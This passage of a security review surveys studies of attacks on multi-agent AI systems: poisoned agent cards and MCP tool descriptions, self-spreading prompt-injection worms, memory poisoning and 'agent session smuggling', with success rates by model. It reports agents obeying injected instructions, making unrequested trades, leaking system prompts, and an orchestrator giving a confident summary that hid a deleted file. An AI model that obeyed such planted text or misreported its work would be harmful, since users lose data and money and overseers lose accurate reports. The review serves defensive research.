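| 10, separate ranking test | 99% | 91% |

The result is indistinguishable from guessing with three copies and somewhat worse than guessing with seven, which suggests a slight preference for the copies, possibly because a higher version number looks like an improvement. Li and colleagues don't break down the results by type of change, however, or explain why the ranking test with ten copies gave 99% when the main test gave about 82%.

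The selection task limits what these figures can mean, because the basic prompt only requires a card that can do the job and doesn't mention finding the original. All the cards advertise the same abilities, so almost any choice is reasonable by that standard. A model could in principle identify the original by comparing the cards field by field, since each copy differs from the rest in one place, but the task doesn't require this, and the method wouldn't work with one original and one copy. Li and colleagues also publish a stricter prompt with an instruction to reject any card without a valid signature, although their card template has no signature field.

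The test shows that a language model is a poor tool for establishing a card's identity. It doesn't measure how persuasive a card's wording is, because the copies add no persuasive text to the original.

### What 100% means for capability cloaking

The second card attack in A2ASecBench is capability cloaking, in which an agent publishes a harmless card but has abilities that the card leaves out. Li and colleagues count an agent as cloaked if it has even one undeclared capability. They report a success rate of 100% in all three domains.

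The deception in this attack lies in the agent's later behaviour. The card has no hidden instructions and doesn't need clever wording to deceive the model. To test the attack, Li and colleagues placed one cloaked agent in an otherwise honest system and ran ordinary tasks. The cloaked agent made up its answers and inflated every number by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. It was also instructed to print a banner stating that all the data was fabricated.

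The attack counted as successful if the system "remains unaware of the cloaked agent". The 100% success rate therefore means that the test system never noticed a mismatch between the card and the agent's behaviour, not that a card fooled a model in every attempt. The benchmark uses its ordinary tasks rather than a separate set of cloaking trials. The result is unsurprising because the test system is sample code that apparently has no component for comparing an agent's behaviour with its card.

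The drop in work quality is more informative. With the cloaked agent present, the system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. One dishonest agent among three remote agents lowered the system's score by between a fifth and a third.

### Results on newer models

The selection studies above that name their models used ones from 2025 or earlier. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but as inspectors that judge whether a card is malicious. They did not measure how often a poisoned card misleads an orchestrator. The best recent evidence on changed plans comes from MCP tools.

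For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026. Their set-up resembles Keysight's. The model had legitimate tools for reading files and sending data to web addresses, a malicious server supplied poisoned descriptions, and the user asked for something harmless. Usually, the attacker wanted the model to send a planted secret to an outside address. The most effective descriptions named a legitimate tool, gave a specific destination and offered a justification, such as a record-keeping rule.

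The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as successful when the model issued a call that served the attack or when data reached the attacker's address. They confirmed that the secret arrived in only 12.1% of the successful cases, but most of the others could not have produced such a confirmation. Many of the calls went to dummy tools that recorded the request without sending anything.

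Newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's 2026 models resisted far better than its 2025 ones, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. In four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

The software around the model offered little protection. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the models in twelve configurations, eleven of them built on agent frameworks, and found none that deliberately checked tool descriptions. Nine of the twelve had overall success rates within three percentage points of one another. An orchestrator's resistance to a poisoned description therefore depends heavily on which model its developer chooses.

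The lowest rates warrant some caution because the 45 scenarios were fixed in advance and drew heavily on published techniques. Shi and colleagues raised the success rate on GPT-4o from at most 32% to 96% by searching for effective wording. A similar search against Claude Fable 5 might find text that works better than these scenarios, though it would start from a much lower success rate.

Newer models seem to have improved less in their choice of tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers attacks on agents that use tools offered by web pages. It compares how often GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the malicious tool with how often GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Among the five attacks that relied on the wording of a description, the average rate fell for three and stayed the same for two. The largest fall was from 45% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to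 an average of 17% for the newer models. Another attack still worked 59% of the time, down from 74%. Two attacks that relied on a tool's presence rather than the wording of its description still succeeded in 94% and 100% of trials.

A model can learn that sending a user's secrets to an unknown address is wrong, whatever a description contains. There is no comparable rule against choosing the tool or agent with the most promising description, because that is normally the right choice.

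## How an instruction spreads forward to later agents

The poisoned Translator card stays in the orchestrator's context. The Payer doesn't read other agents' cards, so the attacker's instructions can reach it only inside a task that the orchestrator writes.

If the orchestrator's model treats the card's claim about the archive address as true, the orchestrator may send the Payer a request to transfer the money, email a summary to the supplier and send a copy to the archive, with the explanation that record keeping requires it. The Payer then receives a stranger's claim as a requirement from its own client.

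The Payer's model reads a task that doesn't mention the Translator, and the manufacturer built the Payer to do what the orchestrator asks. The archive address appears next to the amount and the account number. The Payer has to take all three on trust, because it couldn't make any payments if it refused every detail it couldn't trace.

Sub-agents normally carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) connects this to the confused deputy problem, an old computer security term for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The Translator's provider has no access to payment records, but the Payer does, and it can also send email.

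### What carries the instruction

An instruction spreads most directly through the task message, where it can sit in an attached file just as easily as in the request itself. Piccardo, Italiano and Martino point out in *The Agentic Kill Chain* that an A2A message may pass through several agents before it reaches the one that acts, and that each can add, remove or change content. They also describe attacks that split an instruction across several harmless-looking messages, which are combined only at the final agent. They base their argument on a worked fraud scenario, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

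Artifacts last longer than messages. Li and colleagues describe them as durable outputs that other agents can reuse directly. Suppose the orchestrator also writes a monthly payments report and notes in it that summaries go to the archive address. An auditor's agent at another company might read that report weeks later. Restricting artifacts to structured data wouldn't necessarily help. *A Systematic Survey* cites work in which the fields of structured responses were large enough to hold instructions in ordinary language.

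Shared memory can spread an instruction in a similar way. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and some systems let several agents read the same notes. An orchestrator that saved the archive rule as a lesson about handling payments would keep following it even after the manufacturer had removed the Translator's card. Any agent that read the notes could pick up the rule without receiving a task from the orchestrator.

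A registry that lists the Translator gives the same poisoned card to every orchestrator that looks for a translation service, and no model has to repeat the text along the way. Each orchestrator becomes a new starting point for the attack, but the text still has to get from the orchestrator to the agents that work for it.

### Copied, reworded or only acted on

An orchestrator that accepts the card's claim can do three different things with it, and they have different consequences for the next agent.

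| What the orchestrator does | What the Payer's task contains | What the Payer could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the instruction | The card's sentence, word for word | The attacker's full rule about every payment |
| Paraphrases it | A statement that record keeping requires an archive copy | A similar rule, perhaps weaker or stronger |
| Acts on it without repeating it | One more address among the recipients | An address for this payment only |

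An instruction copied word for word is the easiest to find, because an investigator can search for the original sentence. Paraphrasing defeats that search and can also hide who made the claim. It may make the text more effective if the orchestrator restates it in terms that suit the receiving agent's job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a warning by Madkour-Nada and colleagues about a "morphing contagion", in which each compromised agent adapts the malicious instructions, much as some computer viruses rewrite their own code.

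If an agent acts on an injected instruction but doesn't repeat it in its output, the attack usually stops once that action has done its damage. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a compliance agent that reads a tool response containing an order to approve every request. The agent sends an approval to the orchestrator, which passes it to later agents without checking it again. The approval looks like any other, and a filter searching it for suspicious instructions would find none. The later agents receive a false approval, but it contains nothing that would make them approve other requests.

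The archive attack needs only one altered email, so it can succeed in any of the three ways. Most experiments on spread test a more demanding attack, in which the text must also get each agent to pass it on.

### A simple model of spread

If each hop passes an instruction on with probability *p*, independently of the others, the instruction survives *n* hops with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.6, it survives two hops 36% of the time and four hops about 13% of the time. A single chain of agents is therefore a poor way to spread an instruction unless *p* is very close to 1.

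Agents can also delegate to several others at once. If each affected agent sends work to *b* new agents, it affects *bp* of them on average. With *b* = 3 and *p* = 0.6, *bp* is 1.8, so the number of newly affected agents grows by 80% at every hop. After four hops there are 81 possible chains, and the instruction has a 13% chance of reaching the end of each one, so about 10 agents are newly affected at the fourth hop on average.

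The spread dies out if *bp* is below 1. If *bp* is above 1, the spread tends to grow until it runs short of new agents, but it can still die out early if the first few hops all fail by chance. With the numbers above, that would happen about one time in ten.

These numbers are only illustrative. In the invoice pipeline, the remote agents don't delegate to other agents, so the instruction can't spread beyond them whatever *p* is, and the attacker needs only one hop. The model matters more for large networks where remote agents delegate to other agents or many agents read the same files.

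### Experiments on spread between agents

The best-known early experiment is Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), in which the attack text told each agent to repeat the attack in its own output. This self-replicating text worked better than text without such an instruction in most scenarios, although the systems were mostly simple. *Agent Smith*, also from 2024, used an image to carry the attack. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the adversarial image spread from one agent's memory as simulated agents interacted in pairs, and *A Systematic Survey* reports that it reached over a million agents.

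*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) named the problem "agent cascading injection" and proposed a benchmark for it but did not run one. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) then built a benchmark with 1,356 test cases. They placed one malicious agent in each of six widely used multi-agent systems and checked whether the attacker's goal appeared in the system's final answer. The attacks entered through an agent's inputs, its standing profile or its messages in transit. He and colleagues had already studied message tampering in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025). *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) counts that paper among studies where harmful content spreads through discussion and consensus, without a single overriding command.

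The results varied widely by system and task. With GPT-4o-mini, attempts to hijack coding tasks succeeded 100% of the time in MetaGPT and LLM Debate, but only 20% of the time in CAMEL. On mathematics problems, attacks succeeded no more than 28% of the time in any system. CAMEL's low rate on coding tasks is weak evidence of security, since it solved only 14% of them when nobody attacked it. An and colleagues suspect that it often failed to carry out the injected instructions for the same reason that it failed at its ordinary work.

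The way the agents were connected explained only part of the variation. An and colleagues kept the connections fixed and changed the agents' roles, and an attack that had worked nearly every time became largely ineffective. Systems with a critic, an agent whose job is to find fault with the others' work, were generally safer. To measure spread, they calculated a weighted average of the success rates for each possible malicious agent:

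Σᵢ ( *Lᵢ* / Σⱼ *Lⱼ* ) · *ASRᵢ*

*ASRᵢ* is the attack success rate when agent *i* is the malicious one, and *Lᵢ* is the number of steps from that agent to the final answer. Agents farther from the answer get more weight, because an attack that starts there has to get through more of the system.

#### Agents in a group chat

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack spreads from one agent to the next. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that can talk to one another in chat groups. An infected agent persuades a newcomer to add the attack to its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The newcomer then runs the attacker's command and tries to infect the next agent it meets. Across 2,250 trials, the whole cycle succeeded 63% of the time, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

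Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of passing on the attack. The infected agent typed out the instructions, shared a link to a web page that contained them, or recommended an add-on package. OpenClaw calls these packages skills, but they are installable files, not the skills in an agent card. In chains of up to five hops, the chance of completing each further hop was 0.74 for typed instructions, 0.86 for the web page and 0.96 for the package.

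The web page and the package delivered the attacker's exact words every time, but a model had to write out the typed instructions again at every hop. As the typed instructions spread, they sounded less authoritative, changing from a coordinator's directive to a peer's suggestion, and their steps became vaguer. A poisoned card in a registry is like the web page because each orchestrator that fetches it gets the original text. The orchestrator's request to the Payer is more like the typed instructions.

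Some agents passed on the attack without carrying it out. Kimi-K2.5 ran the attacker's command in 48% of trials but spread the attack in 55%. An operator who looked only for harmful actions would miss some of the agents that spread the attack.

#### Assistants that share only files

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person has a private assistant. The assistants never talk to each other, but the people exchange ordinary files such as reports and handover notes. An assistant reads a poisoned file and saves the attacker's goal to its memory. Later, it includes the goal in an unrelated file it is writing, and another person's assistant reads it there. In the main experiments, infected assistants also send their new files to the attacker's web service, which inserts a fresh copy of the full attack text.

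The experiments covered 36 simulated workplaces and social groups with 3 to 12 assistants each. A single poisoned file led 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna to adopt the attacker's goal, and 98% of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fewer also kept the instructions for spreading it (32% and 71%, respectively), so an assistant can apparently adopt the goal without passing the attack on.

A version without the web service is closer to the invoice pipeline, where nothing restores the attacker's wording after the orchestrator has read the card. The full attack took hold in 21% of assistants on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model tested. It reached a second hop in 30% of runs and a fourth hop in 5%.

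The attack mostly stopped spreading because infected assistants left it out of what they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of their files at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third, though the later figures are based on few files. When they included it, they copied the spreading instructions word for word in at least 72% of cases, so paraphrasing hindered the attack less than omission did.

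The two studies give similar estimates for the chance that a chain continues:

| Study | How the attack travels | Model | Chance of a further hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Typed out by the infected agent | MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Link to a web page | MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.86 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Add-on package | MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.96 |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Memory and files alone | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.73 |
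| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Files restored by the attacker's service | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.71 |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Files restored by the attacker's service | Kimi-K2.6 | 0.84 |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Files restored by the attacker's service | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.93 |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Files restored by the attacker's service | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.98 |

These figures don't measure a single hand-off, so they can't go straight into the simple model. Zhang and colleagues' infected agents had up to three attempts at each target, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a chain continued if any later reader became infected. For GPT-5.6 Luna, an infected assistant repeated the attacker's goal in roughly a third of its files, and a clean assistant that read such a file adopted the goal 69% of the time. These rates suggest that one hand-off worked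 about a quarter of the time, and that the figure of 0.71 reflects several chances to succeed. The Payer normally gets one task per payment, so the lower figure may be the better estimate for a single invoice.

Larger simulations with 30 assistants gave a direct estimate of *bp*. Assistants infected early went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others each, on average, which is above the threshold for growth. But the designers set up file sharing so that outbreaks would not die out too easily, and a real office might share more or fewer files.

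#### Harmful goals and stronger models

Most of the attacker's goals in *Share-Borne AI Virus* were harmless preferences or false beliefs, such as a liking for a particular soft drink. A separate set of runs used goals that would breach security. One closely resembled the archive attack, in that assistants were told to copy an outside address into ordinary emails under the guise of an audit record. Harmful goals spread less well. With GPT-5.6 Luna, chains reached a fourth hop in 8% of runs, compared with 24% for the other goals. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 39% and 76%.

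Stronger models also made the attack harder to develop. An automated search needed 109 test runs to find wording that spread well on GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 on GPT-5.6 Luna. On Grok 4.6, the researchers stopped after 571 runs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second hop about 20% of the time. Still, calls to the target model cost only about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which is not much of a deterrent.

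None of these experiments included the strongest models, on which the first hop may be the hardest. Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned tool descriptions worked in only 0.4% of trials on Claude Fable 5. Unless an attacker finds much better wording for that first step, a chain that starts so rarely is a small risk, even if later agents would reliably pass the instruction on.

### Where independence fails

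The formula *pⁿ* assumes that every hop is independent and has the same probability *p*. This is often wrong, most obviously when agents run on the same model and share its weaknesses. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a case in which one agent fetched a web page with a hidden instruction to delete a file, and deleted the file. A second agent, assigned to verify the work, fetched the page itself, correctly confirmed the title and headings, and carried out the same deletion. Both agents ran on MiniMax-M2.5, so the second agent's check added much less protection than an independent one would have.

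Repeated attempts on the same target aren't independent either. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the first attempt succeeded 48% of the time against GLM-5. If further attempts were independent, the attack would have succeeded against 86% of targets within three attempts, but it succeeded against only 56%. An attack that fails once against a model will probably fail against it again, and the average success rate doesn't show the difference between easy and hard cases.

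The probability can also fall along the way if the text loses its authority or the agents leave it out of what they write, as happened in both studies. An attacker who knows the chain can raise it again. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) describes a method that writes a separate instruction for each agent on the path, tailored to that agent's role and its normal way of handing over work. This requires far more knowledge of the system than the Translator's provider is likely to have.

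Averages for *b* obscure even more variation. In the larger *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections, directly or through later assistants. An orchestrator is in a similar position in a delegation network because it writes to every agent below it, so poisoning its context could matter more than poisoning several agents that delegate to nobody.

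Dramatic forecasts of this spread should be treated with caution. Zhang and colleagues multiply five contacts per agent by the attack's success rate for each model and get 4.2 new infections per agent for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. They then project that most of 40,000 OpenClaw agents would be infected within a few rounds of contact. They measured the success rates but assumed the five contacts and an evenly mixed network.

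### Whether models obey agents more readily than users

*When Child Inherits* (2026), a study of agents that create sub-agents, cites earlier work in which malicious requests from a peer agent succeeded on models that had resisted the same text as a direct injection. The comparison is useful because only the apparent sender changes.

Paul and Nandy's figures support the same conclusion, though less conclusively. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 50 versions of each of 14 attacks. The table gives the share of attempts in which an agent did something outside its permitted role.

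| Where the attack entered | Success rate |
|---|---|
| User input | 19% |
| Messages between agents | 31% |
| Tools, all four attacks | 43% |
| Tool descriptions and parameters alone | 42% |

Attacks in messages between agents succeeded more often than those in user input, but the two sets of attacks were different. Those in user input all targeted the orchestrator, while half of those in messages could target any agent. One message attack tried to make the orchestrator request work from agents outside the intended delegation path, and it succeeded 26% of the time. Each figure is the highest success rate among three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The high rate for tool descriptions is notable because they are the closest equivalent to agent cards in the test, and these agents seem to have been more easily misled by their tools than by one another.

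An and colleagues suggest why messages between agents might be dangerous even if models trusted everyone equally. An outside attacker often has to trick a model into breaking its rules, and such tricks leave recognisable patterns. But a malicious agent can ask for something as part of the work, and its message may look the same as a harmless one.

In A2A, an orchestrator's request has the same "user" label whether a person or a model wrote the words, so the Payer's model may have no way to treat the two differently. Piccardo and colleagues add that the protocol's authentication establishes who sent a request but not whether the request makes sense for an agent in that role. The Payer can verify that a task came from the orchestrator without detecting that part of it came from a translation company.

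### How far anyone has followed a poisoned description

*Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, a poster by Yildirim and Kultekin at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes the attack closest to the path from the Translator's card to the Payer. One agent reads a poisoned MCP tool description and writes malicious text into a shared channel, such as Slack, GitHub or email. A second agent later reads the channel as part of its normal work. Yildirim and Kultekin counted a success only if the second agent then made an unintended tool call with its own permissions. The attack succeeded in 21 of 26 tests, and at least once in every channel they tried.

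That is strong evidence that a description can affect an agent that never read it, but the sample is small and results varied between models. The instruction also spread through a shared channel, whereas a Payer receives a direct request from its client. A direct request probably makes the Payer more likely to comply, but the orchestrator would have to include the attacker's demand in a specific task instead of posting it for anyone to find.

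None of the experiments on spread described above began with an agent card. Keysight's simulation did begin with one, but its hotel agent received only an ordinary booking. Cohen claims lateral spread but gives no details, and neither Li and colleagues nor Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested whether a card's instructions pass to later agents.

The full path from a poisoned card, through an orchestrator's task, to a harmful act by another company's agent is therefore an inference from steps that different researchers tested separately. Each step has worked in at least one test, so the path is plausible. Multiplying the steps' success rates would not give a meaningful estimate for the whole path, because the studies used different models, wording and definitions of success.

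## How influence flows back to the delegating agent

Every task that an orchestrator sends out brings text back in status updates, requests for more input, answers and artifacts. Google Cloud's *Task*, a reference page for developers, describes an A2A task object that holds a status with its own message, a list of artifacts for the results and a history of earlier turns. An orchestrator that loads the whole object gives its model everything the remote agent wrote along the way as well as the final result.

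Suppose a fraudulent invoice has an instruction hidden in its description of the goods, and the Checker's model follows it. The Checker can't pay anyone, but it can report that the invoice matches the purchase order and that the supplier has changed banks, and give a new account number. The orchestrator relies on the Checker for this kind of information, so it puts the new account in the Payer's task. The Checker could also move its task to "input required" and ask for the supplier's recent payments, which the orchestrator might request from the Payer. The Checker can even affect what agents earlier in the pipeline receive. If it adds that the Translator should get complete invoices in future, the orchestrator may send the next invoice, including the bank details, to the outside firm.

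In each case, backward spread to the orchestrator leads to forward spread to an agent that the Checker never contacts.

An attacker can tailor a reply more closely than a card. A card has to serve as one text for every client and relies on a guess about what the system does. A malicious agent writes its reply after seeing a task, so it can refer to the right supplier and amount, and it can try a different approach if the orchestrator refuses. Replies also arrive in the middle of the work, whereas an operator can inspect a card before using it. However, a card can take effect without any call to its agent, while a reply requires the orchestrator to delegate something first, which leaves an entry in the log.

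### How often a reply changes the outcome

In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after a misleading reply arrives. They built 975 pairs of business tasks for A2A and two other agent protocols, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). The two versions in each pair differed only in one property that a legitimate participant could control, such as the content it returned. They recorded whether the change got past the protocol's boundary and, if so, whether it affected the task's outcome.

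For returned content, the results across three models were:

| Protocol | Content got past the boundary | It then affected the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 98.1–99.9% | 88.9–91.7% |
| ANP | 89.1–97.3% | 7.1–19.4% |
| BCS | 78.7–100% | 47.5–98.7% |

Delivery was easy nearly everywhere, but the consequences varied enormously. Later agents sometimes contained the problem by rechecking the task's constraints, asking for evidence or writing their own verification scripts. Liu and colleagues suggest that ANP did well because its checks authenticate the sender without giving the content any authority. The same is true of A2A, so this alone can't explain the difference.

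The A2A figures are high enough to make backward spread a serious concern, although they come from simulated records and approvals. The model that ran the agents also made the judgements that depended on context, such as whether an agent had adopted an unsupported claim, so it may have missed the same errors the agents did.

### Agent session smuggling

Unit 42 published the most detailed demonstration against an A2A client in October 2025, describing an attack it called "agent session smuggling". In this attack, a malicious remote agent receives an ordinary request, sends extra instructions to its client while the task is open, and then returns the result the client expected. In both versions that Unit 42 built, the user's financial assistant consulted a malicious research assistant.

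In the data theft version, the user first asked for an investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant disclosed its system instructions, its conversation with the user, and the names and input formats of its tools.

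In the financial assistant's log, the original request is at row 10 and the final result is at row 28. Rows 11 to 27 are alternating calls and responses between the two agents. The research assistant's log records that the stolen information arrived.

In the trading version, the research assistant sent additional "processing requirements" while the news request was still open. The financial assistant then used its stock-buying tool to buy ten shares the user had never asked for. In its log, the news request is at row 7, four unrequested actions are at rows 8 to 11, and the legitimate response is at row 12. The research assistant had no access to the trading tool, so the attack depended on the financial assistant's permissions. The attacker also had to know which tools the financial assistant had, which could be learned from public information or by stealing the descriptions first. A confirmation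 request outside the model's control could have stopped the purchase.

Unit 42's developer interface displays every internal action, so it showed all of these exchanges. An ordinary chatbot would probably show the user only the news summary they asked for, with no sign of the purchase in the conversation.

Unit 42 demonstrated that the attack can work but reported no success rates, so its demonstrations don't show how reliable the attack is. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use.

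#### Whether the protocol is at fault

Unit 42 says its research reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself. It says the attack exploits the trust between agents and would be possible in any protocol that keeps state between turns. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, since an attacker must first get a malicious agent into the conversation. In the invoice pipeline, the outside Translator is therefore the most obvious source of an attack, but the manufacturer's own Checker can also pass on an instruction that it picked up from an invoice.

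In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned version 1.0 of the protocol's specification into a formal model of its states and transitions, then looked for attacks that remain possible when everyone follows the rules and enables every optional safeguard. They found 11 weaknesses. One is that a task can wait indefinitely in an interrupted state because the specification sets no timeout. The cycle of pausing for input and resuming can also repeat without limit, so a malicious agent can take as many turns as its client allows.

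Another weakness is that the protocol has no field to identify the agent that originally requested authorisation. When the request travels back along a delegation chain to the user, it can appear to come from the user's own assistant. If the user sends credentials down the chain, a malicious agent in the middle can keep them. Solo.io's *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents* illustrates a cruder version, in which a remote agent uses an "input required" update to ask for a one-time login code.

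Lotfi and colleagues checked the credential weakness with a machine-verified model, which proves that the rules allow the attack but doesn't show how often a real orchestrator or user would cooperate. The team reported the weakness to A2A's maintainers and is working with them on a fix.

The two positions can be reconciled. No message format can make a model scrutinise a plausible answer, which supports Unit 42's point. But a protocol can limit how long an interrupted task stays open or require a credential request to identify its source, and A2A currently does neither.

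### Harmful output relayed to the user

An orchestrator can also pass harmful content along without following any instruction in it. In an attack from Li and colleagues' A2ASecBench, a malicious remote agent waits until a user requests a document in a format such as Markdown or HTML, then returns the expected content with a script added. The host forwards the document, and the script could run in the user's browser, where it might leak data or take over the user's session. Li and colleagues call the host a "confused deputy" because the user receives the attacker's content from a trusted source.

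The attack succeeded in 100% of trials in travel, healthcare and finance. A trial counted as a success if a document containing a marker string reached the client agent, whether or not a browser ran anything. The result therefore shows that the test system didn't filter artifacts, not that every user was compromised.

With NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails installed, the success rate was still between 91% and 94%. This result is also hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues placed the guardrail between the user and the front end, while their success criterion depends on what reaches the client agent, further inside the system. If they applied the criterion literally, the guardrail could lower the success rate only by blocking the user's request on its way in. The test would then show little about whether the guardrail can catch a script on its way out.

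Relaying can hide harm as well as pass it on. In the case described earlier from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, two agents obeyed a web page's hidden instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator, running on MiniMax-M3, accepted their reports even though the record of their actions contradicted those reports. It kept both agents in charge and gave the user a confident summary of the page that didn't mention the missing file.

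### Instructions that outlast a task

A task's text often remains after the task ends. A2A groups related tasks and messages under a context identifier, and *Life of a Task* explains that an agent can use this identifier to manage its model's context. This lets a user ask a follow-up question without repeating everything, but the Checker's false note about a new bank account could also still be in the orchestrator's model context several invoices later. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that later agents in a workflow may inherit such text as trusted state.

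Someone outside the conversation might also be able to add to it, because Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A ties each task to the client that created it but defines no owner for a context. A logged-in client that knows another client's context identifier can therefore start a new task in that context. The reply may reveal the victim's earlier conversation, and the intruder's messages become part of the history behind the victim's next request. If the Translator served many companies, one customer could plant an instruction that later affected another customer's replies. The attacker would first have to obtain the identifier, though. Google Cloud's documentation gives a UUID as an example, and a randomly generated UUID is too long to guess in practice.

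A new subagent can also inherit malicious instructions from its parent. In the systems that *When Child Inherits* examines, a subagent may receive all of its parent's memory, a selection or none. If it receives everything, any malicious instruction in that memory is in its context from the start, without anyone having to send it. The paper demonstrates this on a standard installation of OpenClaw and confirms it with models from five other vendors, so the weakness lies in how the framework copies memory rather than in one model.

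#### Long-term memory

An instruction takes effect through an agent's long-term memory only if the agent saves it, the software retrieves it for a later request, and the model acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an attack can fail at any of these stages. A saved entry may rank too low to be retrieved, or the model may reject it as irrelevant.

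*SMSR* (2026) explains that an attacker can influence an agent's memory without direct access to it, because agents write to memory during normal operation. When many users share one store, a single user's conversation can affect everyone else's. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that software retrieves entries without verifying their origin. Its attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average across two agents.

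Some earlier studies reported much higher figures. *SMSR* cites an injection rate of about 98% for MINJA, an attack that plants false records through ordinary queries. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a January 2026 paper attributes MINJA's results to idealised conditions. Memory design also matters. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 task sequences and found all five susceptible, but the effects on later behaviour varied substantially.

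### Poisoning a team's shared memory

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) shows how a team of agents can be misled after the attacker has gone. In its experiment, three agents answered multiple-choice questions by debating for two rounds and then voting. Records of successful debates went into a shared memory, and the agents received relevant records before each new question.

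One agent was malicious. On an earlier question, it helped the team reach the right answer but added a false "correction" to its response and described the future question to which the correction applied. Limiting the correction to that future question kept it from interfering with the earlier one. The team succeeded, so the whole record entered the memory as an example of good work.

Ahn and Chang then measured how often the team switched from the correct answer to the attacker's chosen one. They compared G-Memory, an existing system that organises and selects records, with a simple memory that stored them in full. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 nano.

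| Memory | What the team faced | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Attacker argues directly, clean memory | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Simple | Poisoned memory, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Simple | Poisoned memory and attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory | Attacker argues directly, clean memory | 2.5% | 25.3% | 10.5% |
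| G-Memory | Poisoned memory, attacker absent | 9.9% | 13.9% | 18.4% |
| G-Memory | Poisoned memory and attacker present | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |

With the simple memory, a false claim was far more persuasive when it was presented as part of the team's past success than when one agent argued for it. In a medical example, an honest agent recognised that the drug in the correct answer was the one to avoid in heart disease, but followed the stored guidance and chose the attacker's answer. The agents resisted better on reasoning questions, probably because they could work out the answer themselves.

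G-Memory weakened the attack, mainly because it retrieved the poisoned records less often. Poisoned memory was not always more effective than direct argument, and on common misconceptions it did worse when used alone. Ahn and Chang also added an auditor that reviewed the records afterwards. They counted an attack as successful only if the auditor flagged nothing. With the simple memory, 67.2% of attacks on medical questions still succeeded.

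The attacker had the unusual advantages of knowing the order of the tasks and the exact question it wanted to corrupt. The simple memory also admitted a record only if the team's answer matched an answer key, which a company processing invoices wouldn't have. A real system would need some other sign of success, such as a completed payment, which wouldn't prove that every statement made along the way was true.

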